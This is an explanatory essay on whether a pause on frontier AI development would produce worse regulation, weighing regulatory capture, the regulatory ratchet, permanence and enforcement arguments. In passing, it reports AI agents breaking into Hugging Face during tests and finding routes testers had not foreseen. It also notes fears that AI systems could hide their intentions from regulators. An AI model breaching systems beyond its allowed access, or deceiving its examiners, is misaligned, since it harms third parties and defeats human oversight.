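# Would a pause on AI development lead to worse regulation?

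## What a pause on AI would be, and why regulation enters the argument

A pause on AI development is a stop, meant to be temporary, to training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and would not affect systems already in use. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today.

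Some opponents of a pause on AI development object to the government regulation they expect to come with it. They think the rules would be too strict, badly aimed, shaped by large firms to their own advantage, or impossible to remove, and conclude that a pause would leave worse rules in place than no pause would. Some supporters expect a pause to improve regulation by giving legislators more time to write it. The outcome depends largely on the kind of pause.

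### Kinds of pause

A company can choose to pause. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, when it held up its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez doubts that single companies can hold back for long, because every week of delay lets rivals release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. A pause that a government, legislature or profession imposes or formally declares is usually called a moratorium. Somebody then has to write down whom it binds and check that they comply.

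A pause on AI development can be unilateral, binding one country or company while others carry on, or international, which requires an agreement and a way to check compliance. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years between the United States and China. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus the following month. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run existing ones, while governments found and registered the training chips already in circulation. Each country would pause only if it could verify that the other was pausing too.

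Proposals also differ in what has to stop. A ban on release leaves a developer free to build a dangerous model and use it internally, which is one reason many proposals restrict training instead. These often apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used in training. Some politicians would intervene before training, and in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, which argues against the whole idea of pausing, Leicht counts the bill as one version of a pause because frontier development depends on data centres.

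Then there is the matter of when a pause begins and ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog's summary of a debate from September 2023, sorts the proposals largely on this basis:

- A simple pause starts now and runs for a set time, such as six months.
- A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader's head start allows. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China two years behind, the pause could last almost two years. The difficulty is that nobody may know when the verge has arrived or how long the lead is.
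- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency able to examine frontier models.
- A total stop is for people who expect AI systems to deceive any regulator, or to be too dangerous even to test.

Supporters of a pause also disagree about when it should start. Some would wait until AI reaches human level, because such AI could help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, responds that the later pause would be harder to bring about.

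These differences matter a great deal for the regulatory objection. A leading company could carry out a surgical pause without any new law, whereas a regulatory pause lasts until new law is in place. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 is a regulatory pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it would suspend advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

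Pacing means slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for slowing down so that work on preventing risks can keep up with capabilities. "AI moratorium" has had two nearly opposite meanings. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the topic page *AI moratorium* gathers posts about pausing research that makes AI more capable. In the United States Congress in 2025, the phrase commonly referred to a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have restricted regulators rather than developers.

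### The open letter and the forum debate of 2023

Regulation was part of the pause proposal from the start of the current debate. In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

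The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly. Meanwhile, they wanted policymakers and developers to speed up work on new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. Regulation was therefore both the fallback if the laboratories did not pause and one of the purposes of the pause. But six months is a short time to build a regulator, and the signatories did not make the end of the pause depend on any of these measures being in place.

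About two weeks later, Will Rinehart of Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity made an early version of the regulatory objection in Marketplace's *Could pausing AI development do more harm than good?* (2023). He objected in particular to the government fallback. His example was the European Union's draft AI law, which sorted uses of AI into banned, regulated and unregulated ones. ChatGPT seemed to him to fall into both the regulated and the unregulated category. He feared a rush to regulate or ban something that nobody yet clearly understood, and he compared it with attempts to govern Facebook and Google as if they were telephone companies. He preferred that existing agencies bring cases against firms that harm consumers.

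Rinehart complained in that interview about haste and poor fit, but he did not argue that the rules would be permanent or worse than those Europe was about to adopt anyway. Others made the claim about permanence that September, in a written debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. His announcement, *Debate series*, promised three opening posts on 16 September: David Manheim on how a pause would work, Nora Belrose on its risks, and Thomas Larsen on a concrete policy. *AI Pause Debate Week*, the introduction to the collected posts, cites the open letter as background. West thought the letter unlikely to succeed but credited it with drawing attention to slowing AI as a strategy.

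According to Astral Codex Ten, all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work, and whether it would help. Nobody defended the six-month pause the letter proposed. Most thought companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing.

Manheim wanted an agency resembling the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems with little scrutiny and test frontier models for abilities such as hacking computers or spreading copies of themselves. Matthew Barnett warned that temporary bans have become permanent before and that some regulators have been so strict that they nearly ended the activity they regulate. Belrose expected that safety research would need government approval, that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model,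 and that the decision to lift the pause would become a culture war. Quintin Pope opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer corporations. Campaigners and critics still use most of these arguments in 2026.

The debate was thin because most participants posted their essays and did not engage with the others. Still, Manheim concluded that many opponents were against something other than what supporters were proposing, and that the disagreement was almost entirely about what would happen rather than about values. If he is right, evidence should be able to change people's minds.

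### The objection as a chain of claims

Put together, the regulatory objection has four steps:

1. A pause needs government power, or invites it.
2. Governments use that power to make bad rules.
3. The rules outlast the pause.
4. The result is worse than what would have happened without a pause.

Step 1 is stronger for longer pauses. Companies managed short pauses by themselves in 2026. Besides OpenAI's pause, Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. These pauses are the best evidence of how long companies will hold back voluntarily, and so far they have lasted only weeks. A pause of several years would probably need government controls like those in Fithian and Holliday's plan, which would require governments to register chips and control what manufacturers make.

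Step 2 combines complaints that are hard to reconcile. If the largest firms have shaped a rule to suit themselves (regulatory capture), it is unlikely to severely restrict them. The evidence comes from the laws and bills that politicians and companies have produced since 2023. Some of it suggests that capture can happen without a pause. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, says that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft of October 2026. The draft would have overridden certain state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

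The evidence for step 3 is historical. Barnett's examples include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, bans on genetic engineering, and the decades in which the United States built almost no nuclear power plants. Moratoria that ended on time are evidence against his view, and a finding that something other than a pause made nuclear regulation strict would be too. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says there is little risk that AI development would never restart, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She offers this as a quick impression, so the record of earlier bans should carry more weight.

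Step 4 depends partly on how bad one thinks unrestrained AI would be. Astral Codex Ten accepts most of the case against regulators, saying that they reliably prevent good things along with bad ones, but adds that a person who fears AI might destroy the world may reasonably tolerate this. Grace calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of under-regulation. A supporter of a pause can therefore grant the first three steps and reject only the last. The relevant evidence is an estimate of the danger and the rules that have emerged without a general pause.

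The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each of the four steps were 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the probability that all four hold would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Opponents do not strictly need step 3, because a bad enough rule can do its damage in two years and then lapse. Without permanence, though, they have to show that the rule does severe damage while it is in force.

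Two other objections often appear beside this one. The first is that rivals who do not pause, above all China, would catch up. The second is that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI would leap ahead once it ended. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to sudden progress. Both objections could be true even if governments wrote excellent rules.

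### The baseline

Step 4 compares a future with a pause to a baseline, which is what would happen without one, including the rules governments would make. Comparing a pause to an unregulated industry would make the pause's rules look more burdensome than they are, because some regulation is coming in any case. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several American states have begun passing AI laws aggressively. In a poll that AP ran with the research centre NORC in September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast.

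Whether a pause would lead to worse regulation depends on the baseline, which is uncertain. It might be light, with company promises and a few modest statutes, or it might be harsh. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin imagines the politics after an AI incident at least as shocking as that of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. He expects that if the incident were severe enough, the public might be so angry that politicians would come to see interfering with AI companies as desirable in itself. He also expects that legislators who know little about AI would join in and would need a simple message to sell their measures.

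This forecast comes from someone who wants Congress to act and is urging people to draft good bills now. But opponents of a pause can't easily dismiss it, because many of them believe in a regulatory ratchet, in which legislators tighten rules after each scare and seldom loosen them. A scare can happen without a pause, and if a pause made such an incident less likely, it might even spare the industry the harshest rules. The objection to a pause is stronger if no incident is coming, because regulation without a pause would then be milder.

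Supporters of a pause should be equally realistic about their own side, comparing the pause governments would probably get with the rules governments would probably write without one. In the comments under Belrose's post, a critic complained that she had treated the pause as a temporary measure by some countries, when the proposal was for a stop-gap and rules that would enable stronger international regulation. Belrose saw no difference between the two. She replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does not mean a global pause will follow, and asked whether the first pause would be worse than no pause at all if a global one did not follow.

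### Where matters stand in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has imposed a pause. President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord in September, but it is voluntary. Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Trump can veto what they pass. AP finds no clear consensus on what the core of a bill should be or on whether federal law should override state law. Sanders intends to revive his bill in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Amodei has proposed waiting periods and safety conditions but still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. At the start of December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told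 AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write high-quality legislation.

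## The case that a pause would bring rules worse than none

Critics of a pause expect it to lead Congress and its agencies to write worse rules, whereas Aroneanu expects Congress to write better laws if a pause gives it more time. The critics' reasons come mostly from the economics of regulation and predate AI. Few of these critics want no rules at all, so "worse than none" usually means worse than the light rules they would accept.

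### What Cato would do instead of a pause

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has opposed a pause several times in 2026. Huddleston's *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (14 September 2026) argues that people have found better answers to worries about AI, which balance the risks without shutting down innovation. Her colleague Juan Londoño was more specific a month earlier in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026), a reply to Sanders's letter asking the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause.

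Sanders had cited recent incidents in which AI systems got out of control during tests. Londoño answers that in Anthropic's and Meta's cases the testers had given the models internet access by mistake, so the fault was human. He takes the attack on Hugging Face more seriously, because OpenAI's model found a route that its testers had not foreseen. He proposes building better test environments. He also wants the people who defend computer networks to have the strongest models available, since attackers with slightly weaker models can compensate with more labour. He thinks a pause would let those attackers catch up. Sanders had also cited viruses that Stanford researchers designed with AI's help. Londoño replies that these viruses kill drug-resistant bacteria, and that a pause would stop such discoveries.

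Companies could adopt both remedies without any new law. In his August article, Londoño argues that a pause would sacrifice benefits and rests on a wrong diagnosis, but he does not mention regulatory capture. After the November elections, he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto gave Congress a chance to pass light-touch regulation that deals with the core concerns. Cato is therefore comparing a pause with light rules.

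### Regulators and unequal blame

An agency that approves a dangerous product can expect hearings and bad press, but when it refuses a useful one, the people who would have benefited rarely find out. Officials therefore have a reason to lean towards refusal, even when they are honest and competent.

Suppose an agency has to approve every new AI system before release. A safe system would bring the public 100 units of benefit, and a harmful one would do 900 units of damage. The public blames the agency for all of the damage but gives it credit for only a tenth of the benefit.

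| Decision | Effect on the public | What the agency counts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a safe system | +100 | +10 |
| Approve a harmful system | −900 | −900 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Suppose tests leave a 5 per cent chance that a system is harmful. On average, approval is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50 to the public, so the agency ought to approve. But approval is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 900 = −35.5 to the agency, so it refuses. The public gains from approval whenever the chance of harm is below 10 per cent, but the agency stops approving at about 1.1 per cent. It will refuse every system whose chance of harm falls between those two figures, and hardly anyone will complain.

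The agency's bias matters much less when the possible harm is very large. If a harmful system would do a million units of damage, the public should want a refusal at anything above roughly a 0.01 per cent chance of harm. The agency's cut-off is still about ten times too strict, but at a 5 per cent chance the agency and the public would both want a refusal. The bias would change few decisions unless tests could measure very small risks.

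Officials can also be biased towards approval, because they may care less about damage that falls abroad or comes after they have left office. If the agency in the first example counted only a twentieth of the 900 units, it would approve systems with up to an 18 per cent chance of harm. Politicians can take the blame for slowing AI down, too. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), President Trump has written that only China is happy about a slowdown. Officials who approve medicines do not usually face that accusation, so the theory probably predicts less caution for AI than for drugs.

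Any law that requires approval before release would create these incentives, with or without a pause. A pause also makes refusal the default, so somebody has to sign the decision to restart and will take the blame if it goes badly. A pause with a fixed end date avoids this added problem, provided legislators let it expire.

Some critics would rely on the courts instead of requiring approval in advance. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made this case in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He argued that AI companies already face massive product liability if their systems enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish models that behave unpredictably. Courts have the advantage of judging damage that has already happened. But liability insurance and compensation funds only work if someone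 can pay for the harm afterwards, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that nobody can do that for an existential catastrophe. This is a good reason to require advance approval for the few systems that might cause one, but a much weaker reason to require it for AI in general.

### The regulatory ratchet

After an accident, voters want something done, and a legislator can point to a new rule. Repealing a rule later has less support. Firms that have already paid to comply often want their competitors to pay too, and an official who removes a rule risks being blamed for the next accident, even if the rule wouldn't have prevented it.

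In the Washington Examiner, Londoño applies this to the Trump administration. He argues that more powerful models will inevitably carry additional risks, so if the administration gives up its light-touch approach now, it is likely to impose even harsher regulation when those models arrive. This is a reasonable worry about a government that reacts to every advance. A pause, however, would delay those advances. People could still have accidents with existing models, but no stronger model would arrive to prompt another round of rule-making.

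A pause could also make the ratchet worse by starting it from a stricter position. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman describe the September bill as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026). They count its measures among the most radical ever included in American legislation. If legislators seldom loosen rules, the strictness of the first set matters a great deal, and a law that stops frontier training is about as strict as a first set could be.

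Deregulation may also have its own ratchet. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an August 2025 essay, argues that countries drop safeguards because they fear falling behind a rival, and that the race leaves all of them more vulnerable. Each country's decision gives its rivals a reason to go further.

American politics offers some support for this. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* recounts that in late 2025 a House Republican leader suggested adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. A leaked draft then showed that the administration meant to pursue the same aim through executive powers. Opponents, including some Republican state leaders, delayed the plan for a few weeks before Trump announced that an executive order was coming. China was one motive, along with conservative ideology and money.

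Investment may also make the industry harder to restrain if a government waits. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Once a company with those obligations also has public shareholders, it has a strong incentive to resist any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommend.

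In the United States, both pressures have operated at the same time, as states passed AI laws while people in Washington tried to block them. Neither pressure is regular enough for us to predict which way the rules will move over ten years. The regulatory objection holds only if the pressure to tighten rules is the stronger of the two after a pause, and the contest over state laws gives no reason to assume it would be.

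### Compliance costs and a frozen frontier

In a podcast with the economist John Cochrane, the Cato Institute asks whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without protecting the largest existing companies. According to the theory of regulatory capture, this is likely to be difficult. By the same theory, even a strict rule can suit the biggest firms if it is harder on their competitors.

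Fixed costs are the simplest way for this to happen. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A company seeking a valuation near $2 trillion can afford $200 million a year, but a start-up with $50 million in revenue cannot. Nobody has shown that a law would require anything so expensive, but fixed costs clearly burden small companies more than large ones. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Pausing AI development would be a mistake*, an article from the time of the first pause debate, warns that licences and pre-release testing would shield today's successful companies from competition, and that open-source developers would suffer most.

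The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* uses India as its historical example. Under the License Raj, Indian companies needed government permission for much of what they did. Big businesses hired lawyers and cultivated friends in government, while rules meant to protect small producers kept them too small to become serious employers or exporters. The article proposes guardrails for the largest frontier models, autonomous systems with internet access, and AI tools connected to biological laboratories. Few small firms train the largest models, so the first of these guardrails would mostly spare them, and so would a pause above a high compute threshold.

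Compliance costs do not depend on a pause. More than 20 American states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, and Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues that smaller firms lack the scale to spread the fixed costs of complying with them.

By contrast, only a pause or slowdown can freeze AI companies in their current positions. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. He puts his institute's model about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to a blanket slowdown that the companies coordinate privately,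 because it would favour the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

How far Bellamy is right depends on where a pause sets its limit. If every developer must stop at its current level, his institute stays six months behind. If the limit is the level of today's best models, the institute can keep training until it catches up. A limit below the leaders' current models would be worst for competition, because the leaders could keep selling systems that nobody else was allowed to build. None of these limits would take away the leaders' capital or customers.

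Critics also suspect the companies' motives. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it, as sellers of illegal liquor profit from a ban on legal sales. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the phrase to Amodei and argues that he belongs to both groups. Anthropic would let outside evaluators into its own operations, and it wants governments to require the same of its competitors. The newspaper adds that companies reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, and infers that they were not paying for fewer rules. But the total does not show what the lobbyists asked for, and companies have also sought weaker oversight. The industry draft of October 2026, for example, would limit the government's power to block dangerous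 models.

Amodei says he supports regulation because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate. A cynical executive would ask for the same law as a sincere one, so Amodei's request is weak evidence of his motives. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they should slow down without asking permission, and that if they won't, the public can conclude they wanted regulatory capture all along. This test is unfair if Rodriguez is right that a company cannot hold back alone for long, because even a sincere company would then want a law that bound its rivals.

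Other critics of Amodei worry about capture and reach the opposite conclusion about regulation. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race between a few unencumbered companies is already a recipe for the worst outcomes. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he responds to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to banking regulators by arguing that banking regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the possibility that the companies are offering to oversee themselves to pre-empt government regulation. If so, the large firms could gain as much from no pause law as from a bad one. Evidence that they influence policy does not show whether a pause would increase that influence.

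### Rules written too early

Rinehart complained in 2023 that Europe's draft law had no clear place for ChatGPT. Wiblin sets out a broader version of this complaint from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thinks nobody yet knows enough about the shape and economics of the technology to govern it. Early rules might address rogue AI when the real danger is the concentration of power. They might use compute thresholds to regulate models when the right target is companies, and they might give the job to bodies that AI interests have captured. Legislators would then find it harder to build what was needed, such as open-source alternatives.

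Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and Anka Reuel of Stanford University similarly warn against locking in rigid federal rules before key technologies have matured, according to The Regulatory Review's *Compiling the Future of U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They would rather build on existing sector-specific rules and voluntary governance, and address the risks of specific uses.

Legislators can write poor rules without a pause. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide frontier models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that this duty depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government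 health portal. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. In this case the poor definition seems to have made the rule too weak. Legislators who do not understand a technology can make rules too weak as well as too strict, so their ignorance alone is not enough reason to expect over-regulation.

During a pause, legislators could finish a legal definition before the next generation of frontier models made it obsolete, and the definition would stay accurate for longer. But nobody would gain experience of stronger systems, which are the ones the rules are mainly for. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier go further and deny that limiting computing power gives any extra time for safety. They think it would only ration progress through politics.

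Ball's objection seems too strong, because investigators still have a lot to learn from existing models. OpenAI did not publish its report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face until 26 August. During a pause of a few months, investigators would still have plenty to study. After several years, the lack of newer systems would be a more serious problem, and Ball's objection would be stronger.

### Exemptions for governments

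Some writers on AI-risk forums expect governments to treat AI as they treated nuclear technology. Governments strictly regulated its civilian use while racing one another to build nuclear weapons, its most dangerous use. Armed forces already use AI in drones and in planning, and governments also have uses for it in policing and propaganda. If a law stopped private laboratories but exempted defence programmes, only the state's own systems would keep advancing, possibly under people with less interest or skill in safety.

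Well-organised industries can also win exemptions. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Critics complain that it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms. By their account, a powerful law won by environmental campaigners ended up obstructing clean energy. The forum writers think a licensing system for AI models could turn out equally badly for the people now asking for one.

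The obvious reply is that governments can build military AI whether or not they regulate private companies, and only a rule that bound the state itself could restrain them. Military exemptions are therefore a flaw of AI regulation in general. But they matter more during a pause, because the exempt programmes continue while everyone else has stopped.

An agreement between countries would leave less room for military exemptions. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models. According to NPR, the freeze would last until both governments could ensure that leading AI systems cannot overtake human control. Neither side could accept such a deal if the other's military laboratories were free to carry on, so each would have a reason to demand inspections of those laboratories. A domestic law doesn't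 need a foreign government's consent, so the nuclear comparison is more worrying for a pause by the United States alone.

### Likely worse and inevitably worse

These arguments describe tendencies, so they can show at most that a pause would probably lead to worse rules. Even that depends on what would happen without a pause. If Congress is going to create a licensing agency anyway, unequal blame and compliance costs will exist either way, and critics can count only the harm a pause adds. That harm could still be large, for example if the pause were a domestic law that had no end date, set its limit below the leading developers' current models, and exempted the armed forces.

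The claim that a pause would inevitably lead to worse rules is much stronger, because a single exception would refute it. Critics would have to show that every workable design has these problems, even one with a fixed end date, a high threshold and inspection of government laboratories. They would also have to show that the rules without a pause would never be harsher, even after a disaster that a pause might have prevented. Londoño himself writes only that harsher regulation is "likely". Sacks accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel, yet he thinks a voluntary slowdown by the two companies would allow time for a more intelligent conversation about regulation.

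## The case that a temporary pause would become permanent or oppressive

Bad rules from an AI pause would do less damage if they lapsed on time, but Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, his essay for the 2023 forum debate, that they might not, and that enforcing them for decades could require a police state. Nora Belrose relied on his argument for part of her case against a pause. Permanence and oppression are separate claims, and some of the evidence that a ban could last is also evidence that it would not have to be oppressive.

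### How a pause could turn into a ban

Barnett thinks a pause on AI could easily become law with no end in sight, like the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests. He contrasts such moratoria with those that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

Barnett defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable expiry date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire. By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. His personal estimate of the chance of such restrictions was between 10 and 50 per cent. That estimate covers any law with this effect, so it is not the chance that a temporary pause becomes permanent. Measuring from laissez-faire also overstates the delay a pause would add, because Barnett expected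 every relevant country to regulate AI anyway.

He sees three ways to reach an indefinite pause. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a pause that was meant to be short, as Germany did after it suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011. Or they could make the rules so strict that development stops even though it remains legal, as he thinks happened to the American nuclear industry. Only the German route begins with a temporary pause.

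Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, mainly because he knew of no way to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many people in the debate feared a system that could hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubted that companies could rule this out in decades, let alone six months. This is a good argument against a pause that lasts until new systems are proven safe. It is much weaker against a pause with a set end date, which would expire without anyone having to prove anything.

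His second reason is the leap in capabilities that could follow a long pause. Legislators would see the leap coming and might extend the pause, which would make the eventual leap larger. They could avoid this by raising the permitted level gradually. Belrose doubts that real governments would manage a carefully planned phase-out, but even an imperfect one could avoid releasing ten years of accumulated computing power in a day.

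Barnett also thought a generic campaign for a pause would make a lasting ban more likely, because people who fear for their jobs or like things as they are could take it over. Some influential thinkers had already considered very long delays. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated two decades earlier that a delay of over ten million years might be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. Calls for strict AI rules had gone from rare to commonplace within about a year, and Barnett expected them to intensify as AI improved. The bill and the campaigns of 2026 show that they did, although demands for a long pause are still far from becoming law.

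### A brief pause, an indefinite one, and the alternatives

Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm, but he was much more confident that an indefinite one would be bad. Extra time for safety research and policy helps less the more of it people already have, while the drawbacks of a pause tend to grow as it continues. People would wait longer for cures and for the wealth that AI might bring, and governments would have to work harder to stop anyone from cheating.

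He would rather require AI companies to carry liability insurance and to get a licence before deploying powerful systems, though he admits that both measures are hard to judge without the details. The licence is an odd choice given his worries, because a licensing agency can tighten its conditions until nobody qualifies, which is his third route to an indefinite pause. Developers could still train and study new systems without a licence, however, so researchers could keep gathering evidence that might persuade the agency to loosen its conditions.

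In the comments, David Manheim said he wanted permanent restrictions. Under his proposal, a moratorium would lead to strong, lasting limits on dangerous systems, while experts could approve particular systems they had found to be safe. He compared this to a ban on testing nuclear bombs that still allows laboratory work useful for power plants. Barnett replied that he did not object to good permanent rules, but that a moratorium ordinarily means not building the technology at all until it ends.

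The two men were therefore worried about different kinds of permanence. A permanent ban on safe and useful systems would be alarming in a way that a permanent law against murder is not. Whether Manheim's rules amounted to such a ban would depend on how much evidence the experts demanded. Manheim also thought it foolhardy not to build a "stop button" just because it might never be needed, and he doubted that governments could build one later, in an emergency. A government could have the legal power to stop training without using it, though critics who believe in the regulatory ratchet would expect the power to lead to its use.

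### From cheaper training to a police state

Belrose opposes a worldwide pause. She thinks governments are unlikely ever to agree on one, because each could gain enormous wealth and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. If they did agree, she thinks the global institutions needed to enforce the pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She leaves the details of the tyranny argument to Barnett and Quintin Pope.

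The argument starts with how governments would enforce a pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in the debate broadly agreed that governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and stop exporting them to countries outside the pause. These controls would mostly affect chip makers and the owners of big data centres. They work as long as training a dangerous system takes a lot of specialised hardware.

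Advanced AI may not stay expensive to train. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on making chips raised their price by 1,000 per cent, continued progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Training methods have improved even faster. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. As methods improve, people can reach a forbidden capability with less computation, so the government has to lower its compute threshold to prevent this.

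Suppose a system just above the permitted level costs $1 billion to train when a pause begins. The table shows what it would cost to train ten years later under different assumptions about progress. I assume that the price of computation normally halves every 2.5 years, and the amount of computation required normally halves every nine months.

| Progress during the pause | Cost of training the system | Compute threshold needed to exclude it |
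|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods improve at the old rates | About $6,000 | About 10,000 times lower |
| Chips improve at the old rate, methods at a quarter of it | About $6 million | About 10 times lower |
| Chips stop improving, methods improve at a quarter of the old rate | About $100 million | About 10 times lower |

In the first case, inspecting data centres would be hopeless, because a hobbyist could afford the computation. The government would have to watch ordinary computers or stop people from discovering better methods. Barnett thinks stopping these discoveries would require a global monitoring apparatus and police to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech, since much progress in methods comes from small experiments and published ideas. In the third case, a few companies and governments could still break the rules, but they would need a lot of fairly conspicuous hardware.

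The last step in Barnett's argument is that a pause would be hard to enforce internationally, because a country that defected could become immensely rich. He points out that governments can't even get rid of tax havens, where the rewards for defecting are much smaller. He concludes that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a world government, perhaps created by war against countries that refused to join. To show what such a government might do, he quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a device around the neck that streams video and sound to monitoring stations. He adds that political culture can outlive the regime that formed it, as East Germany's did, so the damage might persist after AI development resumed.

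Barnett calls this conclusion uncertain, and says he would accept a global police state as the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the case for catastrophe was too abstract and had little firm evidence from real systems. That objection has been weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though the break-in falls far short of showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

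The problem with this argument is that a government could end the pause if enforcing it became this burdensome. One commenter on Barnett's essay thought that states and their citizens would almost certainly end a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies and that modern governments have grown greatly over two centuries. His reply makes oppressive government seem more likely in some countries, but a worldwide pause would require rival autocracies to submit to a common authority, which they have been no more willing to do than democracies have.

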